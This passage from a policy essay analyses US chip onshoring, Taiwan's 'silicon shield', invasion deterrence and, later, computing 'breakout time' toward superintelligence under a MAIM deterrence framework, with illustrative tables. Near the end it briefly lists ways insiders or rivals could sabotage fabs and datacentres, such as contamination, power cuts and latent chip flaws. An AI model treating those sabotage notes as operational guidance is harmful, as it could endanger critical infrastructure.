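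Other parts of the trade relationship are less settled. A broader agreement signed in February (USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*) was still pending in May (NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open*). That February, the Supreme Court struck down Trump's April 2025 tariffs, and the administration has been replacing them in stages (Main Street Independent's *Trump administration plans second tariff step over industrial subsidies* (2026)). Some Taiwanese goods have faced a 10 per cent duty since July (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026)).

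A 15 per cent tariff on polysilicon, the purified silicon that goes into wafers, was due to take effect on 4 December. According to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*, it could raise the cost of making chips in America, although companies with American investments can obtain exemptions. Tariff rules can change several times while a company builds one fab, so they are an unreliable basis for an investment that takes decades to pay off.

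### What one fab could supply

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a fab processes 20,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large dies, and 70 per cent of the dies work. If each processor uses two dies, the fab's monthly output is enough for

20,000 × 60 × 0.7 ÷ 2 = 420,000 processors

These figures are illustrative but realistic for a single large fab. In October 2025 Nvidia said it had shipped 6 million Blackwell dies and expected the total to reach 20 million by the end of 2026, including early Rubin dies. The remaining 14 million dies are enough for 7 million two-die processors over about 15 months, or roughly 470,000 a month. One fab devoted entirely to AI could therefore supply about 90 per cent of the dies in Nvidia's forecast, though other companies also need AI chips.

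American imports appear to be on a similar scale. If each processor accounts for $50,000 of a finished server's price, 420,000 processors correspond to $21 billion of servers. The imports Hsiao reports averaged about $24 billion a month.

However, a fab in Arizona has other customers. If one wafer yields 600 of Apple's smaller chips, making 100 million of them a year takes about 14,000 wafers a month. A fab that produces 20,000 wafers a month would have 6,000 left, enough for 126,000 AI processors a month. The government could order the fab to switch to AI chips in an emergency, but the new wafers would take months to make. Each Blackwell processor also needs eight memory stacks, so using all the fab's wafers for Blackwells would require nearly 3.4 million stacks a month.

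Demand is also growing quickly. TSMC expects its revenue to rise by about 44 per cent in 2026. If demand for processors grew at that rate for a year, Nvidia alone would need about 677,000 a month, and the same fab could cover only 62 per cent of those.

A stockpile would help most when combined with domestic production. The table is based on an assumed reserve of 1 million finished processors and assumed demand of 470,000 a month.

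| Domestic output per month | Monthly shortfall | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 470,000 | 2.1 months |
| 126,000 | 344,000 | 2.9 months |
| 420,000 | 50,000 | 20 months |

The second and third rows also assume that American plants can package the dies and get enough memory.

### What the insurance costs

In July 2025 Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said that chips from Arizona would cost between 5 and 20 per cent more than those from Taiwan. This premium adds very little to the price of an AI processor. If a wafer costs $20,000 in Taiwan and yields 42 working dies, the two dies in a processor cost about $950. A 20 per cent increase would add about $190 to a product that might sell for $40,000.

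For the whole fab, the extra cost would be about $960 million a year. A 10 per cent chance of invasion over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, so the insurance would pay for itself if the fab prevented about $91 billion in losses after an invasion. At $40,000 a chip, the fab would produce chips worth that much in less than six months. If the chance of invasion were 20 per cent over ten years, the figure would fall to about $43 billion.

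The calculation supports Hendrycks and colleagues, who accept that domestic fabs cost more and want subsidies to cover the difference. But it leaves out the tax credit and the cost of new packaging and memory plants. Without those plants, the fab would prevent far less of the loss.

### Which side a cut-off would hurt more

TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for most Chinese customers in late 2024, under pressure from Washington. China's chip designers would therefore lose less of their chip supply in a war over Taiwan than American companies would. China would still lose the Nvidia processors it can buy legally, because TSMC makes them.

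China makes far fewer AI chips than the United States buys. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia's forecast implied shipments of more than twice that many processors every month. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026, still less than six weeks of Nvidia's expected shipments. It also planned to use high-bandwidth memory of its own design that year, because American export controls restrict foreign supplies. Huawei does not publish its output, so outsiders can only estimate its progress.

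SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. It prints fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, which is slower and produces more faulty chips. Chinese engineers built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine in 2025, but it had not produced a working chip by the end of that year. The government's target for that was 2028. SMIC's existing machines also need foreign parts and maintenance, which a war could cut off, so Chinese production might fall when China most needed it.

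If an invasion cut off Taiwan's chips, the West would keep its lead at first because the chips already in its datacentres would keep running. The table uses invented numbers to show how long China would need to catch up, depending on how much computing capacity each side adds every year. The West starts with 100 units and China with 15.

| China adds each year | If the West adds 5 a year | If the West adds 30 a year |
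|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.5 years | China does not catch up |
| 30 | 3.4 years | China does not catch up |
| 60 | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that an invasion of Taiwan could give China a decisive advantage in AI. For that to happen, Chinese production would have to grow quickly or the West would have to go years without rebuilding its supply. Their claim that the West would lose more than China is easier to defend, because the West depends far more on new chips from Taiwan. Domestic fabs matter most if Chinese chipmaking improves rapidly, because they could keep the West's capacity growing too.

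### Stockpiles, allied fabs and preventing a war

A reserve of 1 million processors could be ready much sooner than a fab. At $40,000 each, they would cost $40 billion, slightly more than the CHIPS Act set aside for manufacturing incentives. The processors would age quickly, because Nvidia releases new models about once a year. The government could limit the loss by regularly selling the oldest ones to datacentres and replacing them. Once American packaging plants open, it might be cheaper to store memory stacks, which the plants could combine with new dies from Arizona.

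Allied fabs would spread the risk and could draw on workers and suppliers that America lacks. TSMC is building a leading-edge fab next to its older plant in Kumamoto, Japan. According to the Congressional Research Service, the older plant helped establish good relations with Japanese suppliers and training programmes for local workers. Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese company, aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027. But Japan is closer than America to the likely fighting, and would probably become involved if American forces used their bases there.

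Europe is safer but has less to offer for AI. TSMC's Dresden plant is for older types of chip, used mainly in cars and industry, and Intel cancelled its planned Magdeburg fab in 2025. The Netherlands contributes more through ASML, whose machines every advanced fab needs.

South Korea already makes most high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung can also make advanced logic chips there. South Korean fabs could help if fighting stayed close to Taiwan, but a wider war could disrupt their shipments too.

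Preventing an invasion would protect all of these suppliers, including the packaging plants that America cannot yet replace. It would also avoid the deaths and economic damage of a war, which no supply of chips could make up for. Domestic fabs are worth their modest extra cost in case deterrence fails, provided they do not make Washington less willing to defend Taiwan.

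## Whether American fabs weaken Taiwan's protection

Many people in Taiwan fear that fabs in Arizona will make their island easier to abandon. They regard the chip industry as a "silicon shield" that deters China from attacking and gives other countries a reason to defend Taiwan. If American companies could buy the same chips at home, that reason might weaken.

Craig Addison, a journalist who covered Asia's electronics industry, first set out the idea in a newspaper article, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), and popularised it in a 2001 book. He argued that an attack on Taiwan would cut off much of the world's supply of computers and networking equipment and wipe trillions of dollars off technology shares. He thought this made American intervention "highly probable", and compared it to the 1991 Gulf War, which he thought had more to do with Kuwait's oil than with its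 freedom. According to Taipei Times (2009), Andy Grove of Intel called the situation "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction".

People now use "silicon shield" for two separate claims. Addison's main claim was that Washington would fight for Taiwan because it needs the chips. Asia Times describes an updated version, in which Beijing holds back from attacking because China's own economy needs them. American fabs mainly affect the first claim, and American export controls affect the second.

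### Does Beijing hold back because of chips?

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" and cause economic turmoil on both sides (Taipei Times (2022)). He saw this as a deterrent. Matt Pottinger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told a conference in Taipei that Taiwan's chip industry would not deter China (Taipei Times (2023)).

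China's restraint doesn't settle whether chips protect Taiwan, because China has refrained from invading for more than 75 years and Taiwan's chips have been important for only about the last 25. Sceptics add that Beijing wanted the island long before Taiwan had a chip industry. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replies that this explains why China might invade, but not why it hasn't. Chips could be one of several deterrents. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open how much chips contribute.

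Export controls have weakened the half of Taiwan's shield that comes from China's own need for Taiwanese chips. An invasion cannot deprive China of chips it already cannot buy, such as the advanced AI chips TSMC no longer makes for most Chinese customers. McKinney argues that the more chips the controls deny China in peacetime, the smaller the shock of losing the rest in a war. A war would still hurt China's electronics industry, which buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan, but this half of the shield is now weak in AI, the field that matters most for MAIM.

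### Would Washington fight for chips?

In 1996 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, and President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups. Addison interpreted the deployment partly as a warning to China not to disrupt the island's exports. But President Truman had sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in June 1950, before Taiwan made any chips.

An opinion piece in Taipei Times (2025) calls the silicon shield a myth for this reason, and dates America's determination to keep Taiwan out of communist hands to 1945. That date is too early, because Truman ruled out military help for the island in January 1950 and changed course only when the Korean War began. The United States also ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980. American support therefore does not depend on chips, but it has varied a great deal without them. The threat to the chip supply could still sway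 a president who was undecided about a war.

### The case that onshoring erodes the shield

When TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States in March 2025, opposition politicians in Taiwan protested. Fu Kun-chi, the chief whip of the Kuomintang (KMT), asked where Taiwan's security would be if TSMC became the "American Semiconductor Manufacturing Company". Former president Ma Ying-jeou called the deal a "major national security crisis", according to Michigan Public (2025). Huang Kuo-chang, chair of the smaller Taiwan People's Party, said it would "hollow out" the island, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump trade policy feeds Taiwan's growing US skepticism*.

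Remarks from Washington have added to these fears. Trump said in July 2026 that America could have half of the chip market by the time he leaves office. His officials have demanded that 40 per cent of chipmaking move to the United States by 2028, which Taiwan's government says is not feasible (Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan rejects possibility of transferring 40% of the island's semiconductor capacity*). The Stimson Center notes that some prominent Americans openly say Taiwan's fate will not matter once enough production has moved. It argues that such talk undermines pro-American politicians in Taiwan and helps those who favour Beijing.

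The United States could also meet its most urgent needs long before it matched Taiwan's total output. In January 2026, Focus Taiwan reported a forecast that TSMC's capacity in Arizona would eventually reach 150,000 wafers a month or more, close to American demand for AI chips.

Polls suggest that Taiwanese people object much more to losing their best technology than to investment abroad. In a February 2025 survey by a Taiwanese think tank, 84.8 per cent opposed letting TSMC transfer its 2-nanometre process to the United States (Lu, *Majority in Taiwan opposes TSMC tech transfer to U.S.*, 2025). But opinion on the $100 billion investment was almost evenly split in the Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation's *March 2025 Public Opinion Poll* (2025), with 43.8 per cent negative and 42.8 per cent positive. In the February survey, 62.5 per cent also agreed that the shield would bring America and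 other Western countries into a war, while 30.8 per cent disagreed (Taipei Times, 2025).

The German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan's Growing Distrust of the United States* cites another poll, in which a majority thought that making advanced chips in America weakened the shield. More than 80 per cent attributed the investments to American pressure, although President Lai Ching-te denied it. These polls do not measure whether the shield works, but they matter for deterrence because people who expect their ally to desert them may be less willing to resist an invasion.

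### Keeping the newest process at home

Taiwan's government has tried to preserve the protection its chip industry provides by limiting which technology companies may use abroad. Under its "N minus 1" rule, they can make chips abroad only with processes at least one generation behind the best in Taiwan.

The government has not applied the rule consistently. Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwanese government lifts foreign chip making restrictions* reported that a minister had dropped the limit and left such decisions to companies. TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025) reported that another minister confirmed in March 2025 that the limit would apply to TSMC's new American investment. The legislature then amended the law on industrial innovation so that officials must approve large investments abroad and can attach conditions (heise online's *TSMC not allowed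 to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US*). Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* reported that the government has since considered a stricter limit of two generations. When TSMC raised its American investment again in July 2026, the cabinet promised to work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026)).

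Even the stricter limit might change little. TSMC plans to start making A14 chips in Taiwan in 2028. If A16, the process between N2 and A14, counts as a generation, N2 will then be two generations behind, and TSMC could still meet its target of making N2 chips in Arizona by the end of the decade.

The rule also doesn't reserve the production of AI processors for Taiwan, because they can use older processes that the rule allows in Arizona. For the next few years, Taiwan's packaging plants will probably do more than the rule to keep American AI companies dependent on the island.

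### The case that Taiwan will stay protected

Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's economy minister, answers worries about the shield by pointing to the 16 fabs and packaging plants that TSMC plans to build in Taiwan. *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (Tseng, Lin and Chao, 2026) reports that he does not expect the United States ever to build as many. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported his October prediction that Taiwan would still make 70 to 80 per cent of the world's chips in 2035. He presumably meant advanced chips, since Taiwan's share of all chips is far smaller.

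The economist Lien Hsien-ming expects less than 15 per cent of TSMC's most advanced production to be in America by 2029 (bne IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026)). The Stimson Center thinks it will probably take decades for the United States to develop advantages like Taiwan's cluster of suppliers and skilled workers. If these forecasts are right, Taiwan will remain important to the world economy. But American willingness to fight for Taiwan may depend more on whether the United States can supply its own essential needs.

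American fabs could even tie the United States more closely to Taiwan. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries that TSMC's investment may come to seem like "a large bribe" and help drag America into a war with China. He opposes fighting for the company's factories, so he fears the reverse of what the Taiwanese opposition fears. His fear is plausible while the Arizona fabs still rely on Taiwan for new processes and packaging, but less so if they become self-sufficient.

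Taiwan's fabs may also attract an attack. In June 2022 Chen Wenling, a Chinese economist and former government research director, called for seizing TSMC to protect China's industry. McKinney warns that if Chinese chipmakers fail to catch up, export controls could leave China no way to get ahead in computing except by capturing Taiwan's fabs. Chen's remark is weak evidence of official plans, and captured fabs would soon run short of foreign parts and maintenance. But if some Chinese leaders see the fabs as worth seizing, moving production to America makes Taiwan slightly safer.

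David Feith, a former White House official, considers Taiwan's role in AI irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. But he told a forum in Taipei that he would be concerned if Taiwan underinvested in its defence (Fan (2026), in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). Missiles and sea mines would make an invasion harder whatever happened to the chip industry.

### Threatening to destroy the fabs

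In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) propose that Taiwan announce it would destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, perhaps through an automatic mechanism, and that America prepare to evacuate the engineers. They think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if America intervened, so they want to deter an invasion through the harm China would suffer afterward, without threatening a war between great powers. They cite Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron ore mines to deter Nazi Germany.

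Washington would pair the threat with a clear statement that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that Beijing would not think it had to invade to avoid losing the island for good.

Critics have raised several objections:

- **Cost.** Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, said that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replies that an invasion would already have caused enormous damage.
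- **Credibility.** The chip industry produces about a fifth of Taiwan's GDP, and Beijing might doubt that a government would destroy it. An automatic mechanism would help, but a false alarm could then set it off.
- **Taiwan's defence.** The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, and that an embargo on chip sales to China would work better.
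- **Necessity.** Other critics think China could not run the fabs without foreign suppliers. McKinney expects Chinese engineers to manage eventually, as they have with older machines.

By 2024 McKinney preferred the gentler method of having ASML remotely disable its extreme ultraviolet machines, which the company can reportedly do. This would avoid explosions and involve a foreign company whose own factories were not at stake. But the shutdown signal would have to reach the machines, and China could cut the 15 undersea cables that link Taiwan to the internet.

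Taiwan's threat to destroy its fabs if China invades carried a severe punishment when China relied on TSMC's best chips. Export controls have since restricted China's access to those chips, so destroying the fabs would now mainly keep China from capturing them. American fabs might make the threat more credible, because Washington would have less reason to stop Taiwan from carrying it out. But they could also tempt an American president to accept the loss of the island as long as China did not get the chipmaking machines.

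### Whether Beijing should wait or act

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when a bargain would spare both sides the cost. One reason is that power shifts. A rising state cannot bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger, so a declining state may fight while its chances are better. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks if

δq − p > c(1 − δ)²

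Here p is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, and q is its chance in the next period. The harm fighting does to the declining state is c, measured in periods of holding whatever is in dispute, and δ is how much that state values the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, c is 5 and p is 50 per cent, the declining state attacks only if q is above 61 per cent, so a sudden shift in power is much more dangerous than one spread over many years.

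If American fabs gradually make Washington less willing to fight for Taiwan, China is the rising state in Fearon's argument and has reason to wait. Taiwan, the declining state, could hardly attack China, but it has reason to slow the transfer of its technology and to demand weapons and firmer guarantees while America still needs its chips.

Beijing might still act early for other reasons. McKinney and Harris point out that China loses more by waiting as Taiwanese people identify less with the mainland. The fabs may also create a deadline, because an invasion today would do great harm to American AI but would do much less once Arizona could supply finished processors.

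The table shows how this could reverse the decision. Suppose that Beijing values Taiwan at 100, and that it would lose 40 by fighting Taiwan alone and another 100 if America intervened. In this example, the chance of intervention falls from 70 per cent now to 30 per cent in ten years, and Beijing values a gain in ten years at 60 per cent of the same gain today. The second row adds what Beijing would gain by cutting off America's chips, which falls from 40 now to 10 in ten years.

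| What Beijing wants | Attack now | Attack in ten years, at today's value |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −10 | 18 |
| Taiwan and damage to American computing | 30 | 24 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the AI race could affect when China acts. China should wait if it mainly wants Taiwan, but fear of falling hopelessly behind in AI could make acting now more attractive. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that the pursuit of superweapons could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes".

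Such a China could sabotage the fabs or their power supply without invading, and it would lose few AI chips of its own. The sabotage would slow the growth of American computing capacity but would not stop an intelligence recursion on chips already installed. It would also give Washington the reason to fight that Addison described. Fabs in Arizona would reduce what China could gain from sabotage in Taiwan, so the most dangerous years are probably those before the Arizona fabs can replace the island's output.

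American fabs affect American promises sooner. Washington's need for Taiwan's chips makes a promise to defend the island over the next few years fairly believable, but everyone can see that this need may shrink by 2035. Taiwanese people already doubt American leaders' willingness to protect them more than America's ability, according to TPOF's *October 2025 Public Opinion Poll* (2025). A formal treaty could strengthen the promise, but Beijing might treat it as a step towards independence and attack before it took effect.

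### What would decide the question

The best test will come when American plants can make and package AI processors without Taiwan, perhaps around 2029. If Washington then sells Taiwan fewer weapons, sends fewer ships through the strait and speaks less firmly about defending it, the opposition's fears will look justified. The Philippines would be a useful comparison because it is an American ally that faces Chinese pressure but makes no advanced chips. Chips would probably be the cause if American support weakened only for Taiwan, but probably not if it weakened equally for both.

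Testing whether dependence on Taiwan's fabs restrains Beijing will be harder. If it does, Chinese military pressure should grow as that dependence falls, but the pressure could also grow because China's armed forces are getting stronger. Records of Chinese leaders weighing the loss of TSMC against the value of the island would be much better evidence, but foreign governments are unlikely to see them before a crisis.

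## Domestic computing capacity as a head start towards superintelligence

A country with its own fabs can keep making AI chips even if a war cuts off supplies from Taiwan. Most of those chips would do ordinary work, but the government could redirect them to a superintelligence project and perhaps finish it before rivals could respond. Governments have faced a similar problem for decades with civilian nuclear technology, which can be diverted to weapons.

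### Nuclear latency

A state has nuclear latency if it could build a nuclear bomb but has not done so. In practice, this means it can enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 states that have had one of these abilities. Ten obtained nuclear weapons, and another 17 had weapons programmes at some point. Alliances and rivalries are better than energy needs at explaining which states acquire the technology.

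Fuhrmann (2024) argues in *Influence Without Arms* that nuclear latency can protect a country in several ways. The country can threaten to build a bomb if someone attacks it, or to build one and then use it. It can also come so close to a bomb that nobody is sure whether it already has one. Fuhrmann's chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* gives the example of Ivan Kukoč, a Yugoslav general who warned in 1977 that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it.

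The effect depends heavily on whether the state seems to want a bomb. Fuhrmann compared how pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. When one rival acquired the technology to make a bomb but did not race to build one, the pair's foreign policies became 8 to 12 per cent more alike. When that rival did race, their policies became 10 to 32 per cent less alike. States that held back also faced fewer crises, while those that rushed to build a bomb set off arms races and ran a significant risk of preventive attack. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed to benefit, because they could make a bomb quickly but few foreigners believe they are trying.

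Mehta and Whitlark are more pessimistic. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, they find that latency invites coercion without deterring anyone. Tristan Volpe, who studies how weaker states use latency to win concessions from superpowers, finds that a moderate amount gives the most leverage. He explains in a piece for the NPS Foundation that a state with too little latency cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb, while a state with too much cannot credibly promise not to.

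Fuhrmann's results support the idea that a country can build computing capacity safely if it convincingly renounces a bid for superintelligence. But he could classify each nuclear programme in hindsight, whereas a rival has to judge at the time. Volpe's finding is a warning for the United States, which may already have so many chips that its promise of restraint would be hard to believe.

### Chips and centrifuges

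AI chips resemble the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to make, and computing is the most expensive part of frontier AI. In both cases, ordinary civilian work gives a state a large head start. Enriching uranium for a power station takes roughly two-thirds of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Similarly, a company could train a model for its customers and later use it to start an intelligence recursion.

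Inspectors know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb requires, but nobody knows how much computing superintelligence requires. A country can also limit its centrifuges for years with little harm to its economy, whereas limiting chips would hold back every business that uses AI. Finally, a state that builds its first bomb becomes harder to attack but cannot dictate terms to the nuclear powers. A state that reached superintelligence by having AI develop better AI might be able to dictate terms to other states, so its rivals have more reason to act early than a nuclear newcomer's rivals do.

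### Calculating breakout time

For nuclear weapons, breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to lengthen it from two or three months to about a year. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies the term to the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities, probably in violation of an agreement. A simple version is

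breakout time = compute the project needs ÷ compute the state can redirect to it per day

Suppose a state redirects one million chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them busy 40 per cent of the time. Each day they perform

1,000,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations

A training run of 10²⁸ operations would take about 145 days. It would use more than 3,000 times as much computing as training DeepSeek-V3 did, but the 10²⁸ figure is only an assumption about what a dangerous project would need.

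The calculation assumes the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. One million of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in 64 days. Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100 equivalents, using their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but low-precision.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) reports that the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. If these shares apply to the world total, the United States had about 14 million H100 equivalents and China about 2 million.

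| What a state redirects | H100 equivalents | Time for 10²⁸ operations | Time for 10²⁹ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's datacentre in Horinger | 81,000 | 4.9 years | 49 years |
| One million chips | 1 million | 145 days | 4 years |
| All of China's chips | 2 million | 72 days | 2 years |
| Five million chips | 5 million | 29 days | 289 days |
| All of America's chips | 14 million | 10 days | About 100 days |

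These times are illustrative, and the last row is unrealistic because no government could take every chip from every user and link them in one training run. But a third of America's chips would be nearly five million. A single site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, may already be enough for the one-million case. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI datacentre, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100 equivalents.

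China's figure is especially uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China would need about 90 days to perform 10²⁸ operations at the low end of that range and about 50 days at the high end.

### Planned capacity

American companies plan to build much more computing capacity. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) describes Stargate, a $500 billion programme by OpenAI and its partners that aims for 10 gigawatts of AI computing by 2029. It also describes Terafab, a chipmaking venture by Tesla, SpaceX and xAI that would cost $55 billion at first and perhaps $119 billion in all. Terafab aims for more than a terawatt of capacity a year, a hundred times Stargate's total, so for now it is best treated as an ambition.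 Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) projected that the leading machine of 2030 would have two million chips and cost $200 billion. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform 10²⁸ operations in about two weeks.

Chinese plans are harder to find. Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of planned AI computing clusters up to 2030 for lack of information (Federal Reserve, 2026). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Huawei's Horinger site will grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, at a cost of $13.3 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

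Imports could improve China's position much faster than its own fabs could. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the sale would raise China's stock from about two million to five million H100 equivalents and cut its breakout time from 72 days to 29.

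### Making, hosting and controlling chips

A processor made in Taiwan may sit in Malaysia, belong to an American company and run a Chinese customer's model. The countries involved have different kinds of power over the processor.

| Question | Present position | Why it matters for a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the chips? | TSMC makes almost all the leading ones, mostly in Taiwan | It determines how quickly a state can add or replace chips |
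| Which country hosts them? | The United States hosts most of them | The host can seize them, cut their power or let inspectors in |
| Who decides what they run? | Owners and the customers who rent from them | These companies can start a project, or refuse to |

Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But its *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A lot of AI computing also takes place outside the top laboratories (You). A developer could therefore expand a project by renting more chips, without building a datacentre that a satellite might spot.

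American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, with some restrictions, as Epoch AI explains. Rented chips help China's economy but are less useful for a breakout, because the host government or the owner could switch them off.

Onshoring chip production shortens America's breakout time if it increases the total supply of chips or keeps them coming during a war. A new fab in Arizona has no such effect on the day it opens, and if its chips only replace imports from Taiwan, the American stock grows no faster than before. The Trump administration's plan to give the armed forces priority access to private datacentres in an emergency could have a more immediate effect, because it would increase the share of existing chips that the government could redirect.

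### How much warning a rival would get

A rival has to notice the project, decide what to do and carry out an attack. Suppose these steps take 60, 20 and 10 days, or 90 in total. If the project needs a new training run of 10²⁸ operations, the rival completes its attack 55 days before the run ends if the project has one million chips, but two months after it ends if the project has five million.

A recursion would add to the warning time if rivals could still stop it after it began. Abecassis estimated that it would last days to weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja estimated months or years. In one scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the step from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts takes 18 months. The table adds the time for any new training run needed to the length of the recursion.

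| Length of the recursion | Existing model is good enough | New run on one million chips | New run on five million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 14 days | 159 days | 43 days |
| 3 months | 90 days | 235 days | 119 days |
| 18 months | 548 days | 693 days | 577 days |

A rival that needs 90 days to respond would be too late if the recursion took two weeks, unless the developer first needed a long training run on one million chips. If the recursion took 18 months, the rival would have enough time in every case. The speed of the recursion therefore matters more than the length of the first training run.

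More chips could also speed up the recursion. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its pace. On that assumption, five times as many chips would shorten an 18-month recursion to about eight months. In Gan's version of the 18-month scenario, half of the progress comes in the last three months, so a rival that waited for clear proof could lose most of its warning time.

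Delaney points out that the United States could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs in small steps, so that China never saw a clear moment to intervene. Each new datacentre would be an ordinary commercial investment, but together they could shorten breakout time from months to weeks.

### Why a pause gets harder to maintain

Gan models how this growth could affect an agreement between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop advancing for three years but keep installing chips. The follower could secretly break the agreement and catch up through its own research and what it learns from the leader, with more chips available the later it starts.

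| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monthly chance of detection needed to deter it | Would both countries pay for that much monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 3.1% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.5% | No |

The agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months, even though neither country has cheated and the visible gap between them has not changed. If computing capacity doubled every three months instead of every six, this would happen after about 11 months. Building chips faster would therefore leave less time to negotiate a lasting settlement.

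Gan chose the values for illustration, and real growth has been slower than the model assumes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In its main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader then resumes work and still reaches expert-level AI first.

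However, the detection rates in the table are low for a matter of national survival. They are high enough to make cheating a bad choice, because a country that is caught ends up in a damaging race. But a follower that cheated anyway at the start would still have a 68 per cent chance of succeeding.

A large stock of chips can also help sustain an agreement. In Gan's model, the threat that the other country will restart its own research deters cheating, and that country can restart only if it has kept the means to do so. This form of latent deterrence gives even a peaceful state a reason to keep its chips, and it requires no attack on datacentres.

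### Replacing sabotaged chips

Domestic fabs weaken the threat behind MAIM because they let a country recover from an attack sooner. If an attacker destroyed one million processors and blocked imports, a fab making 420,000 a month could replace them in about two and a half months once production was under way. Without a fab, the country would have to wait until the blockade ended, which could take a year or more. If an attack delays a project by three months instead of a year, the attacker has to strike four times as often to hold it back, with a risk of war each time.

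| Form of attack | What the victim has to replace | How much a domestic fab helps |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting a training run | Lost computing time | Not at all |
| Disabling power or cooling | Transformers, pumps and chillers | Not at all |
| Destroying a datacentre | The building, its equipment and its chips | Partly |
| Blocking chip imports | The missing supply | A great deal |

Most of MAIM's escalation ladder would therefore work as well as before. The United States has about 14 million H100 equivalents, so it could also replace a million destroyed processors by taking them from other users. It would already have the buildings and power for them. For now, America's existing chips would help it recover from sabotage more than its fabs would. China has far fewer spare chips, so domestic production could matter more to its recovery.

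Spare chips are also a more practical protection than burying datacentres. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

### Fabs as targets

Hendrycks and colleagues say that insiders could covertly sabotage chip fabrication plants, among other targets. These plants are vulnerable because slight contamination or a brief power failure can ruin months of work. A saboteur could also introduce a subtle flaw that makes chips fail after they reach the datacentre.

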